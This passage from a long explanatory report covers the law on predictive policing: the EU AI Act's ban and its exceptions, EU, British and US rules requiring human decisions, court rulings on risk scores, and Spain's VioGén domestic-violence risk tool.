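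The argument fails for stops, searches, home visits and arrests, even without the laws that require a human decision. Police who acted on every flag would be consistent, but at the 7.5% precision of the earlier example, most of the people they targeted would be harmless.

Automatic rules are easier to defend when they remove a burden. Chicago's software, for example, could have deleted any score that hadn't been updated for a year. If that removed someone who was still a risk, an officer with current evidence could have put them back.

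## What does the EU ban, and why?

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone, such as their behaviour. The EU has not banned predictive policing as a whole, or policing in which software acts without human involvement, although people often say it has.

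In Article 5(1)(d), "solely" refers to what the prediction is based on. It is easily misread as referring to a lack of human involvement, because EU data protection law has separate rules on solely automated decisions, which depend on whether a human took part. A police force can break the Article 5(1)(d) ban even if an officer approves every score. The ban would not stop a force from letting software send patrols to high-crime streets with nobody checking.

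| What the system does | An officer assesses the case | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Scores people from personal traits alone | Banned | Banned |
| Scores a suspect against whom police already have verifiable facts | Not banned | Unclear |
| Ranks streets by past crime | Not covered | Not covered |

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the most detailed guide to the ban. Its examples show how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the Act, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

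### Three conditions

The ban applies only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
3. The assessment rests solely on profiling the person, on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

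Under the first condition, both the company that sells a system and the police force that uses it can break the law. The company can do so before any officer acts on a score. The Act covers only AI systems, so an officer who suspects people because of their nationality and car, without using software, does not breach it. Other laws may still forbid this.

The second condition covers predictions made at any stage, from crime prevention to a prisoner's return to society. According to the European Commission, it covers offences someone may be preparing or attempting now as well as those they might commit later.

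The third condition also covers group profiles. Suppose analysts use past cases to describe a typical gang member. A system that compares a particular man with that description is profiling him, although the description alone is not a prediction about anyone. The Act's Recital 42 (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles) gives a non-exhaustive list of personal characteristics: nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

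### Facts before scores

It is hard to say when a prediction rests "solely" on profiling. EU law defines profiling so broadly that even a score calculated from a person's convictions counts. Read literally, the ban would cover almost every personal risk score. The European Commission reads it more narrowly, holding that a prediction can fall outside the ban if it also takes other elements into account, especially objective and verifiable facts that police established beforehand.

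The article's one exception to the ban lets police use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The person making the assessment must therefore have evidence before using the software. The Commission mainly has in mind cases where police already have a reasonable suspicion.

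Suppose software gives a man a high terrorism score because of his age, nationality, address and car. An officer verifies all four facts and signs the form. None of the facts links him to a crime, so her signature does not make the system lawful. A longer review would help only if she found evidence of a crime, and even then the police would already have used a banned system to pick him out.

The Commission contrasts this with an investigation into a possible armed robbery. Police suspect two people who have taken part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. They then use software to combine crime forecasts for particular places with number-plate records of the suspects' vehicles. This is lawful under Article 5(1)(d) because the officers had grounds to suspect both people before they used the software.

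Another of the Commission's examples fits the wording less well. An AI system monitors a crowd and classifies someone's behaviour as suspicious and dangerous, and a human reviews the classification before anyone acts. The Commission places this outside the ban because the assessment concerns what the person is actually doing. But the software makes the first assessment, so it is odd to describe the human assessment as "already" based on facts. The example would be easier to defend if the reviewer could see the behaviour on video and judge it independently.

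Human involvement also doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, the category for systems that the Act allows but regulates. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring someone to review the output.

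### Examples on each side of the line

The European Commission is more confident about some of its examples than about others:

| System | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Presumably |
| Searches all tax returns for likely tax crimes, using traits such as dual nationality and number of children | Normally |
| Scores children's risk of violence and property crime through the risk levels of relatives and friends | Probably |
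| Helps a judge decide whether to detain an accused person before trial | No |
| Helps officials decide on a prisoner's early release | No |
| Helps an officer assess whether someone serving a sentence outside prison will break its conditions | No |

In the example about children, police register the highest scorers, monitor them and refer them to youth services. A child could get a high score just because a brother has one. Any verifiable facts about crime in the brother's record are about him, not the child.

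Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, adds the example of police who predict riots or terrorism solely from people's facial features.

The permitted tools can use much of the same personal information as the banned ones. In the pre-trial example, the judge's tool uses age group, income, social behaviour and employment. Police could not identify a man as a likely criminal because he was young, poor and unemployed, but once prosecutors had charged him, those facts could count towards the risk score shown to a judge. The Commission treats the accusation or conviction as the factual basis, and the traits as support.

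The European Commission takes the same approach in the law enforcement chapter of its draft high-risk guidelines. For example, it classes a tool that scores the reoffending risk of young suspects in police detention as high-risk instead of banned, on the grounds that detention follows from verifiable facts linked to a crime. It reasons similarly about tools for probation officers and prisons.

On this reasoning, few of the person-based systems described earlier would clearly fall under the ban if police used them in the EU. HART scored people police had just arrested, so it would probably count as high-risk. Chicago's list is harder to classify, because it included people whose only recent arrest was for speeding and many who were no longer suspected of anything. Pasco County's "at risk" label for schoolchildren with poor grades or many absences would more likely be banned, if the software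 behind it counted as an AI system.

OxRec, which is already used in the Netherlands, scores convicted offenders, so it too is probably high-risk rather than banned. The European Commission cites it when describing the opportunities that crime prediction offers police with scarce resources. But *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, reports that an investigation found OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The Dutch probation service used it about 44,000 times a year, which would mean roughly 11,000 misjudged cases. The Dutch justice ministry told the service to adjust OxRec or stop using it. A tool can be too inaccurate to use and still fall outside the ban, because Article 5(1)(d) does not require predictions to be accurate.

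### Maps, companies and spies

Place-based forecasting falls outside the ban because it does not assess any particular person. The European Commission gives the example of a system that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime so that police can decide where to patrol. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude such systems from the high-risk category unless they link predictions to identifiable people. The systems most exposed to the feedback loops described earlier may therefore be subject to neither the ban nor the duties for high-risk systems.

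The ban can cover a map if its results feed into a personal score. If software rates a street as dangerous and then adds points to each resident's score for living there, it is assessing people, and the ban applies if it relies only on their personal details. The guidelines do not discuss the reverse case, in which data about people feeds into a score for a place. For example, the Dutch Crime Anticipation System uses the distance to known suspects' homes. The ban probably does not cover this system because it does not score individuals, although police may still end up patrolling outside those homes.

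The European Commission says the ban applies to private firms when the law gives them police powers, when police ask them to make predictions, or when they have a legal duty to look for likely offenders. For instance, a software company could break the ban by searching bank transactions and phone data for likely human traffickers at the request of police. Banks must screen customers for money laundering, but the Commission considers this lawful if they use only the objective data that anti-money-laundering law specifies and have people verify the results.

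The ban does not normally cover a firm that profiles customers to protect its own business. For example, an online shop can look for signs of payment fraud, even though fraud is a crime, because predicting crime is incidental to protecting its money. This makes sense if the shop only declines an order, but the customer could face more serious consequences if the shop passed its suspicions to the police.

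The ban protects only people, so a tax authority can score companies for their risk of fraud. But the ban can also protect sole traders and independent professionals, such as lawyers, because they are people as well as businesses.

The ban also does not cover predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. A government could not avoid the ban just by relabelling a crime as an administrative offence, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law. Courts look at how national law classifies the offence, but also at its nature and the severity of the penalty.

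National security is a bigger gap, because the AI Act does not apply to systems that authorities use exclusively for that purpose. An intelligence agency could therefore use a system that the police could not. A system sold for both national security and law enforcement must comply. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission's guidelines do not explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins. That boundary could decide whether the ban applies in counter-terrorism, where police and intelligence agencies often watch the same people.

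The ban also does not bind every police force in the EU. Under Recital 41 of the AI Act, Danish police are exempt from the ban on using such systems because Denmark has opted out of EU justice policy. Ireland has a narrower exemption. The ban does not apply to British police.

### The reasons for the ban

Recital 42 of the AI Act bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and states that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". An earlier EU directive on the presumption of innocence applies only once someone is suspected or accused of a crime. The AI Act extends the principle to an earlier stage, when police have no particular crime in mind and software has merely given someone a high score.

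This reason applies even if the predictions are accurate. Suppose age, address and type of car together predicted burglary very well. Police who acted on those predictions would still be treating a man as a likely burglar because of what other people with similar cars had done. The ban makes no exception for accurate systems of this kind.

Requiring facts also gives people something to contest. If police suspect a man because of a message in a chat group, he can show that someone else used his account. He could not contest a suspicion based on his place of birth in this way. The Future of Privacy Forum links this requirement to the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

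The principle that people should be judged on their own behaviour is harder to reconcile with the tools that the Act permits. A parole tool also predicts what a prisoner will do partly from what similar prisoners did after their release. His conviction gives the state a reason to assess him that it lacks with an ordinary resident, but any future offence is still hypothetical for both of them. The Act seems to do more to shield people with no established link to crime from prediction than to ensure that everyone is judged on their own behaviour.

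Bias is another reason for the ban. The European Commission warns that predictions from historical crime data may perpetuate or reinforce bias, overlook important facts about the individual and undermine trust in the police. These are good reasons to be wary of personal scores, but they do not explain why the Act bans some predictions and still allows police to use criminal records and maps based on discovered crime, which can also be biased.

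### How the ban became narrower

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated these predictions instead of banning them. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, they were classed as high-risk until the European Parliament moved them to the list of banned practices.

Parliament widened its proposed ban in stages. In April 2022, its lead committees published a draft that would have banned individual risk assessments. *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*, by the digital rights group Access Now, welcomed this but objected that the draft omitted predictions about locations and groups. By May 2023, the committees' text would have banned predictive policing systems "based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour", according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

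The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023), which called it a "full ban". Fair Trials' *EU Parliament approves landmark AI law* celebrated the ban, which the campaign group had been demanding since 2021. Both were describing a negotiating position that Parliament still had to agree with the member states' governments. Headlines like these may be partly why people believe the EU has banned predictive policing.

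The wording in the final law, adopted in June 2024, is much narrower:

| | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the prediction | "Based on" profiling or personal traits | "Based solely on" profiling or personal traits |
| Past criminal behaviour | Named as a banned basis | Not mentioned |
| Location | Named as a banned basis | Not mentioned |
| Whose risk | Individuals and groups | Individuals |
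| Exception for supporting a human assessment | None | Included |

Removing past criminal behaviour from Parliament's text may be the change with the largest practical effect. That text covered predictions of reoffending as well as first offences, so it would apparently have banned tools like OxRec and HART. Under the final law, using a person's criminal record can keep a tool outside the ban.

It is less clear that Parliament's text would have banned crime maps. The press release lists location separately from profiling, but the full text, which Fair Trials published, refers to "the person's location" as part of profiling or assessing someone. A map that only counted past burglaries might have been lawful under either version.

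### Is "solely" a loophole?

Campaigners got only part of the ban they had supported. In *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, praised Parliament for upholding "red lines" on predictive policing and other uses of AI. AlgorithmWatch, another campaign group, lists predictive policing as only "partially banned" under the final law.

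Critics can argue that the word "solely" makes the ban easy to avoid. A vendor could add one piece of police information to a banned system and claim that its scores are no longer based solely on profiling. Suppose the system flags anyone with 60 points or more. A man has 64 points for his age, address, debts and nationality, and 4 more for an old intelligence report that mentions his name. He would be flagged without the report, but including it lets the vendor make that claim.

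The European Commission anticipates this by requiring any additional elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that nobody can circumvent the ban. The intelligence report would probably fail this requirement, since the man would be over the threshold without it. A regulator could test for this by removing the extra information and checking whether the same people are still flagged, though the guidelines do not prescribe this test.

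This is a good answer if the police information is a token addition, but a weaker one if it affects the result. Suppose the man has 40 points for his traits and 28 for three arrests that never led to a charge. Without the arrests, he would not be flagged. The arrests are substantial and anyone can verify them, but like the arrests in Chicago's model, they do not establish that he committed a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines define "objective and verifiable facts."

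One example in the draft high-risk guidelines suggests that the European Commission may not apply the ban very strictly. The example is software that monitors people's online posts, analyses their language and contacts, and flags them for possible extremist affiliation. The Commission accepts that this predicts people's likely behaviour for law enforcement, yet it classes the software as high-risk rather than prohibited. It explains why the software is not social scoring, which the Act bans separately, but not why Article 5(1)(d) does not apply. The reason may be that extremist affiliation is not in itself a crime, so the software does not predict an offence, although police would presumably want the flags because they fear that offences will follow.

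The Commission also allows for exceptions beyond the one in the article but doesn't list them, and it expects a case-by-case assessment. Companies and police forces will often make the first assessment themselves. People who don't know they have a score can't easily challenge it.

The ban rules out scoring the general population on nationality, debts or family ties, including with systems that nobody has built yet. But the critics have a point, because it does much less about the person-based systems that police are known to have used, most of which included arrests, convictions or other police records. The ban's reach depends more on whether these records count as objective facts about a crime than on whether a vendor can avoid the ban with a token addition.

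### Enforcement

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Regulators can fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, as Pingen (2025) explains in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Such fines could deter a large software company, but a police force has no turnover, and the Act lets each member state decide to what extent regulators can fine its public authorities. An order to stop using a system may therefore deter police more than a fine.

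Enforcement began much later than the ban. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) stated that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026, and that member states were still choosing the responsible authorities. It found a lack of practical experience with the bans, and most of the governments the Commission consulted saw no need yet to change the list of banned practices. As of early December 2026, the enforcement rules have applied for only four months, so the ban's effect on police remains largely unknown.

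The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but did not change Article 5(1)(d). It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as tools that predict reoffending, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These duties include human oversight. Until then, a police force whose system falls just outside the Article 5(1)(d) ban does not have to meet them, although data protection law already applies.

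## Which other laws require a human decision?

EU law generally forbids police from letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect people, but member states can pass laws that allow it. Britain had a similar rule until Parliament voted in 2025 to relax it. The United States has no general law on the question. Unlike the AI Act's ban, the European and British rules depend on whether a person really made the decision.

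### The EU rule for police

The rule for police is Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. It requires member states to prohibit any decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. A member state can authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. A parliament could therefore allow a fully automated decision and offer the person a human review afterwards.

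Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers most other organisations and would normally cover a benefits agency like Michigan's. Article 22 also allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. The police rule has no exception for consent, which makes sense because a suspect is rarely free to refuse.

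Legal effects include changes to someone's rights or legal status, such as a fine or an arrest. The directive does not define "significantly affects", and courts have not settled how it applies to most predictive policing. The wording suggests these answers:

| What happens | Does Article 11 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software fines a driver and nobody looks at the case | Yes, so a law must authorise it |
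| Software puts a man on a list, and officers visit him every week because of it | Probably |
| Software sends a patrol car to a street with many burglaries | Probably not, because the decision is not about a particular person |
| An officer weighs a score against a witness statement and makes an arrest | No |

Article 11 also bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health. This ban applies even when a human has reviewed the case.

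The right to human intervention is of little use to people who don't know that software made the decision. Under Articles 13 and 15 of the directive, member states can let police withhold information to protect an investigation or public security, so a person on a secret list might never know to ask for a review.

### What counts as human involvement

A decision isn't necessarily a human one just because an officer signed it. The most detailed guidance is *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), by the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection regulators. It requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as quoted by Lexgo, a Belgian legal website. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*,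 a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives rubber-stamping automatically generated profiles as an example of what does not count as meaningful oversight.

Suppose software lists 200 people for home visits, and a sergeant has 20 minutes to approve the list. She has the authority to remove names, but she can't consider the evidence in six seconds per person, so her review would not meet the standard. A review by an analyst who spends an hour on each file but has no authority to remove names would not meet it either.

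An officer who studies a case properly and agrees with the software has still made a human decision. The guidelines do not require reviewers to reject any particular share of recommendations. They are not binding. They interpret the GDPR rather than the police directive, but both laws use the phrase "based solely on automated processing".

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) rejected an argument by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that its clients made the actual decisions. A company or police unit that produces scores may make a similar argument, that it only gives advice and someone else decides. In the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose how it had weighted the information.

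The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have to explain it because the bank had made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

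The same reasoning could apply to police. Suppose a regional analysis unit scores suspects, and custody officers refuse 98 of every 100 high scorers a place on a programme that would keep them out of court. The score might then count as the decision, even though an officer signs every refusal. Article 11 would then require a law that authorises the scoring and provides safeguards.

The ruling does not settle such cases, because it interprets the GDPR and concerns a company separate from the lender. A police force that calculates its own scores has less excuse for being unable to explain them. The judges also did not specify what percentage of refusals would show that someone relied too heavily on a score. Careful officers might refuse 98 of 100 people because the other evidence against those people was strong. A court would need to know how the officers reached their decisions as well as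 how often they agreed with the software.

### How the EU court wants matches checked

The CJEU described human review in more detail in a case about air passengers. Under a separate EU directive, airlines send booking data to national passenger information units. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review each match individually before passing it to police or other authorities.

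In the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, the judges noted that at least five out of six people identified by the software in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. If the software flagged 600 people, at least 500 would be wrong. The judges still accepted the system as a suitable way to fight serious crime, but held that its suitability essentially depended on the human check working properly. They set several requirements:

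- Reviewers need clear, objective criteria, so that they treat similar cases alike.
- Reviewers must not pass on a match unless it gives rise to a reasonable suspicion, or if they have reason to believe the result is discriminatory.
- The unit must keep records of its reviews, so that others can check whether they were lawful.
- The authorities that receive a match must give the human review priority over the software's result where the two differ.
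- People affected must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court.

The judges also ruled out self-learning AI that can change its criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. One reason was that the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. Another was that a reviewer may be unable to tell why an opaque program flagged someone, which could make the review pointless and leave the person without an effective way to challenge the result.

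A model that developers train once and then leave unchanged might avoid the first objection, but not necessarily the second. Durham's HART model, for example, did not change with each new suspect, but it was too complex for anyone to follow in practice.

These requirements come from the law on passenger data, so they do not automatically apply to every police risk score, but they are the best indication of what the CJEU expects when software flags many innocent people. They are much stricter than a rule that an officer must approve each flag.

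### Germany limits the analysis itself

Human review can't prevent the harm of searching through people's data, because the software has already done the search before an officer sees a result. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed this in February 2023, in a case about police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse used a platform based on Palantir software that could link information from separate police databases. Hamburg had a similar law but had not yet used such a system.

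The court held that the Hesse and Hamburg laws violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of their personal data. The laws let police analyse data to prevent serious crimes even when there was no sufficiently specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

The judges held that data analysis can be lawful, but that the legal conditions must become stricter as it becomes more intrusive. How intrusive it is depends on the data and the method. They considered software particularly intrusive if it is self-learning or assesses how dangerous a person is. If a law allows highly intrusive analysis, police need evidence of a sufficiently specific danger to something especially important, such as a person's life or liberty. A police force that scored everyone in its files just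 to see who ranked highest would struggle to meet this condition, even if officers then checked the names carefully.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act will require human oversight of permitted high-risk police systems, such as tools that predict reoffending, but it will not require a person to make each decision.

Article 14 mainly covers design. Vendors must build a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its results, and reject or reverse them. Overseers must also be able to stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police from this requirement,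 which does not cover crime predictions.

Article 26 covers the organisations that use a system. A police force must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk.

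Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. A police force would have to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the force will do if something goes wrong. The 2026 Digital Omnibus allows forces to reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments. This should save work, but a force could miss harms such as wrongful stops if its earlier assessment dealt mostly with data security.

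A police force could comply with these articles and still break the Law Enforcement Directive. Suppose a well-trained officer checks a system's error rate every month and can switch it off at any time, but the software adds people to a list for home visits without anyone reviewing their cases. The officer's oversight might be adequate under the AI Act, but adding people to the list this way would probably still be an unlawful automated decision under the directive unless national law authorised it.

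### Systems already in use

Less than a week before these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the duties themselves remain, including the competence and training requirements in Article 26.

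Many systems will have even longer to comply:

| High-risk police system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| First sold or put into service on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Introduced earlier, with a significant design change after that date | When the design changes |
| Introduced earlier and not significantly changed | By 2 August 2030 |

The 2030 deadline applies to systems intended for public authorities. It was already in the AI Act, but the delay means more systems can qualify for it. Without the delay, a reoffending prediction tool introduced in September 2026 would have had to comply from the start, but it now has almost four years to do so.

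The deadline depends on when a vendor first introduced that type and model, not when a particular force bought it. If a vendor sells its first copy in November 2027, a force that buys an identical copy in 2029 can still use the 2030 deadline. This gives vendors a reason to keep selling an old design, even if a new one would be safer.

It may be hard to tell when a design has changed significantly. Retraining the same model on another month of arrests might not count, while adding health records or switching to a different algorithm more plausibly would. The Law Enforcement Directive still applies, so the delay does not allow police to automate serious decisions.

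### Britain relaxes its rule

British police used to have a rule much like Article 11. Under sections 49 and 50 of the Data Protection Act 2018, they could not make a significant decision by automated means alone unless the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this rule with one that generally allows such decisions, subject to safeguards. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Britain has also replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR, which covers most organisations other than the police.

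The old restriction still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or religion. Police can automate these decisions only if the person explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises it. Criminal records and postcodes do not count as sensitive data for this purpose, so a score based on arrests and addresses could fall under the more permissive rule.

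For other significant decisions, police must tell the person and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. A force can skip these steps for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. If software ordered a search, officers might search the person before this review took place.

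The 2025 Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the standard could become stricter or weaker without a new Act.

More than 30 civil society groups opposed the change as it went through Parliament. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* quotes their warning that police could automate decisions based on someone's postcode, socioeconomic status or even regional accent.

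The old rule covered only significant decisions, so it never stopped police from automating routine work such as sending out advice about locks. This weakens the strongest argument for the change, which is that automation can save time on such work. The change matters most for the decisions that can do the most harm. The new safeguards may help people correct mistakes, but they give less protection than having a person examine the case before police act.

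In June 2025 Siân Berry, a Green MP, tried to ban predictive policing through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, with support from eight other MPs. Her wording, which was close to the European Parliament's broad position of 2023, covered predictions based on past criminal behaviour and a person's location. She argued that the technology would infringe privacy and the presumption of innocence even if it were accurate. A second amendment would have let people request human involvement in any police decision about them.

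The bill became law on 29 April 2026, apparently without the ban. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions no restriction on predictive policing. In August, several forces were still listed as having tools that score individuals.

### The United States has no general rule

No federal statute generally requires a human decision when American police use predictions, but the Constitution limits what officers can do based on them. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer who stops someone on suspicion of a crime has needed specific facts that make the suspicion reasonable. An unexplained risk score would probably not be enough by itself.

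Police can often avoid this problem by finding a traffic violation. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop can be lawful even if the officer's real reason is different. An officer who stops a speeding driver because of a Border Patrol tip may therefore never have to justify the prediction behind the tip.

The best-known American case on risk scores, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerned a Wisconsin judge who referred to a high-risk COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the developer kept the scoring method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the score had not been the deciding factor.

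It also barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing a score must carry a warning to judges about its weaknesses, including that it is based on data about groups and that studies have raised concerns about racial disparities.

These limits are hard to enforce because a score might lead a judge to choose a longer sentence, which the judge could then justify by the seriousness of the crime. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU looked at how often a poor score led to a refusal, while the Wisconsin court relied largely on the judge's own account of the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts.

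Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It classes AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, train the staff who use them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

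The memorandum does not cover city police or sheriffs. Even a federal agency could argue that its software falls outside the definition because the main basis for a stop was a traffic violation rather than the software's flag.

Some cities have made their own rules. New Orleans and Oakland banned predictive policing within months of Santa Cruz. San Jose instead adopted principles for how all its departments, including the police, use AI. Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime* presents these principles as a useful model. Local rules protect residents only from their own city's use of the technology, so a federal agent could still act on a prediction in Santa Cruz.

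## What is a human reviewer meant to add, and do reviewers add it?

Laws that call for a human decision assume that the person will improve it. Suppose software flags a man as likely to commit a violent crime, and police are considering weekly visits to his home. A reviewer could help in five ways:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Catch errors | Notice that the score counts another man's conviction |
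| Add facts | Learn from his landlord that he moved away in March |
| Weigh proportionality | Decide that a phone call would be enough |
| Give reasons | Tell him what evidence led to the visit |
| Bear responsibility | Answer for the visit if it was a mistake |

The most detailed evidence on whether reviewers do these things comes from a Spanish police system and a Dutch probation tool. Most of the controlled studies involve judges, officials or members of the public instead of police officers.

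### How Spanish police use VioGén

VioGén estimates the risk that a man reported for abusing his partner or former partner will attack her again. Spain's Interior Ministry launched it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country.

A New York Times investigation, republished by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), describes the version that police used until 2025. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man had used a weapon. The software weighted the answers and rated the woman's risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Police patrolled near the homes of women with higher ratings and tracked the men's movements, while women with lower ratings mainly got follow-up calls.

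The ministry's *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020) describes the rating as a probability estimate to help the officer decide. In practice, officers accepted it about 95% of the time. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) traces this figure to an audit by the research group Eticas. The audit had limited data, but Spanish officials later gave the New York Times the same figure.

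Frequent agreement with the rating doesn't by itself prove that officers failed to think, because the rating already reflects some of their judgement through the answers they supply. This is clearest in the Basque Country's separate tool, where officers decide whether a man is "very jealous", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*. An officer who underestimates the danger may give answers that lead to a low score, which then seems to confirm the officer's view.

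### Women rated low risk

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, and that he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. Neighbours had heard her screams during the January attack, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but police interviewed neither group. A reviewer trying to add facts to the assessment would have interviewed them first.

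Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain. VioGén had assessed 247 of them. The ministry would not disclose their ratings, but journalists found ratings for 98 in reports by a judicial agency, and 55 of these were negligible or low.

These numbers are alarming, but they don't show that the ratings were worthless. About 83% of active cases in 2024 had a negligible or low rating, so if ratings had nothing to do with danger, we would expect about 81 of the 98 women to have had one, not 55. Killings were nearly four times as common among women with higher ratings, even though those women got more protection. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different years. The ministry also says that some of the women were killed more than a year after the first assessment or by a different partner.

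Killings are also too rare for an officer to predict well. Partners killed about 1 in 3,300 of the women VioGén had assessed. Further abuse is much more common. About 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible reported being harmed again, so a low rating does not mean that a woman is safe.

Judges were supposed to provide another check. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order, the day after VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The judge refused, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge was the second official to consider her case, but relied on the same score as the first.

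A higher rating did not guarantee protection either. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died in a fire at her home three weeks after a request for protection was denied. Police arrested her former partner.

The ministry credits VioGén with reducing repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. The system may well have helped, but the fall could also reflect other changes in policing, the law or reporting. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* found almost nobody who thought things would be better without it. Researchers who worked on the tool with the government did much of the published evaluation. Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped to create VioGén, dismissed the Eticas audit because it did not use VioGén's own data. His criticism is fair, but the government had refused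 to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

### What the revised version changed

The ministry announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and the new rules took effect on 30 June. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the official protocol, abolishes the lowest rating, explaining that it had seemed to contradict later attacks, some of them serious. The remaining ratings are low, medium, high and extreme. "Low" now means that a woman's risk is average among women who have reported abuse.

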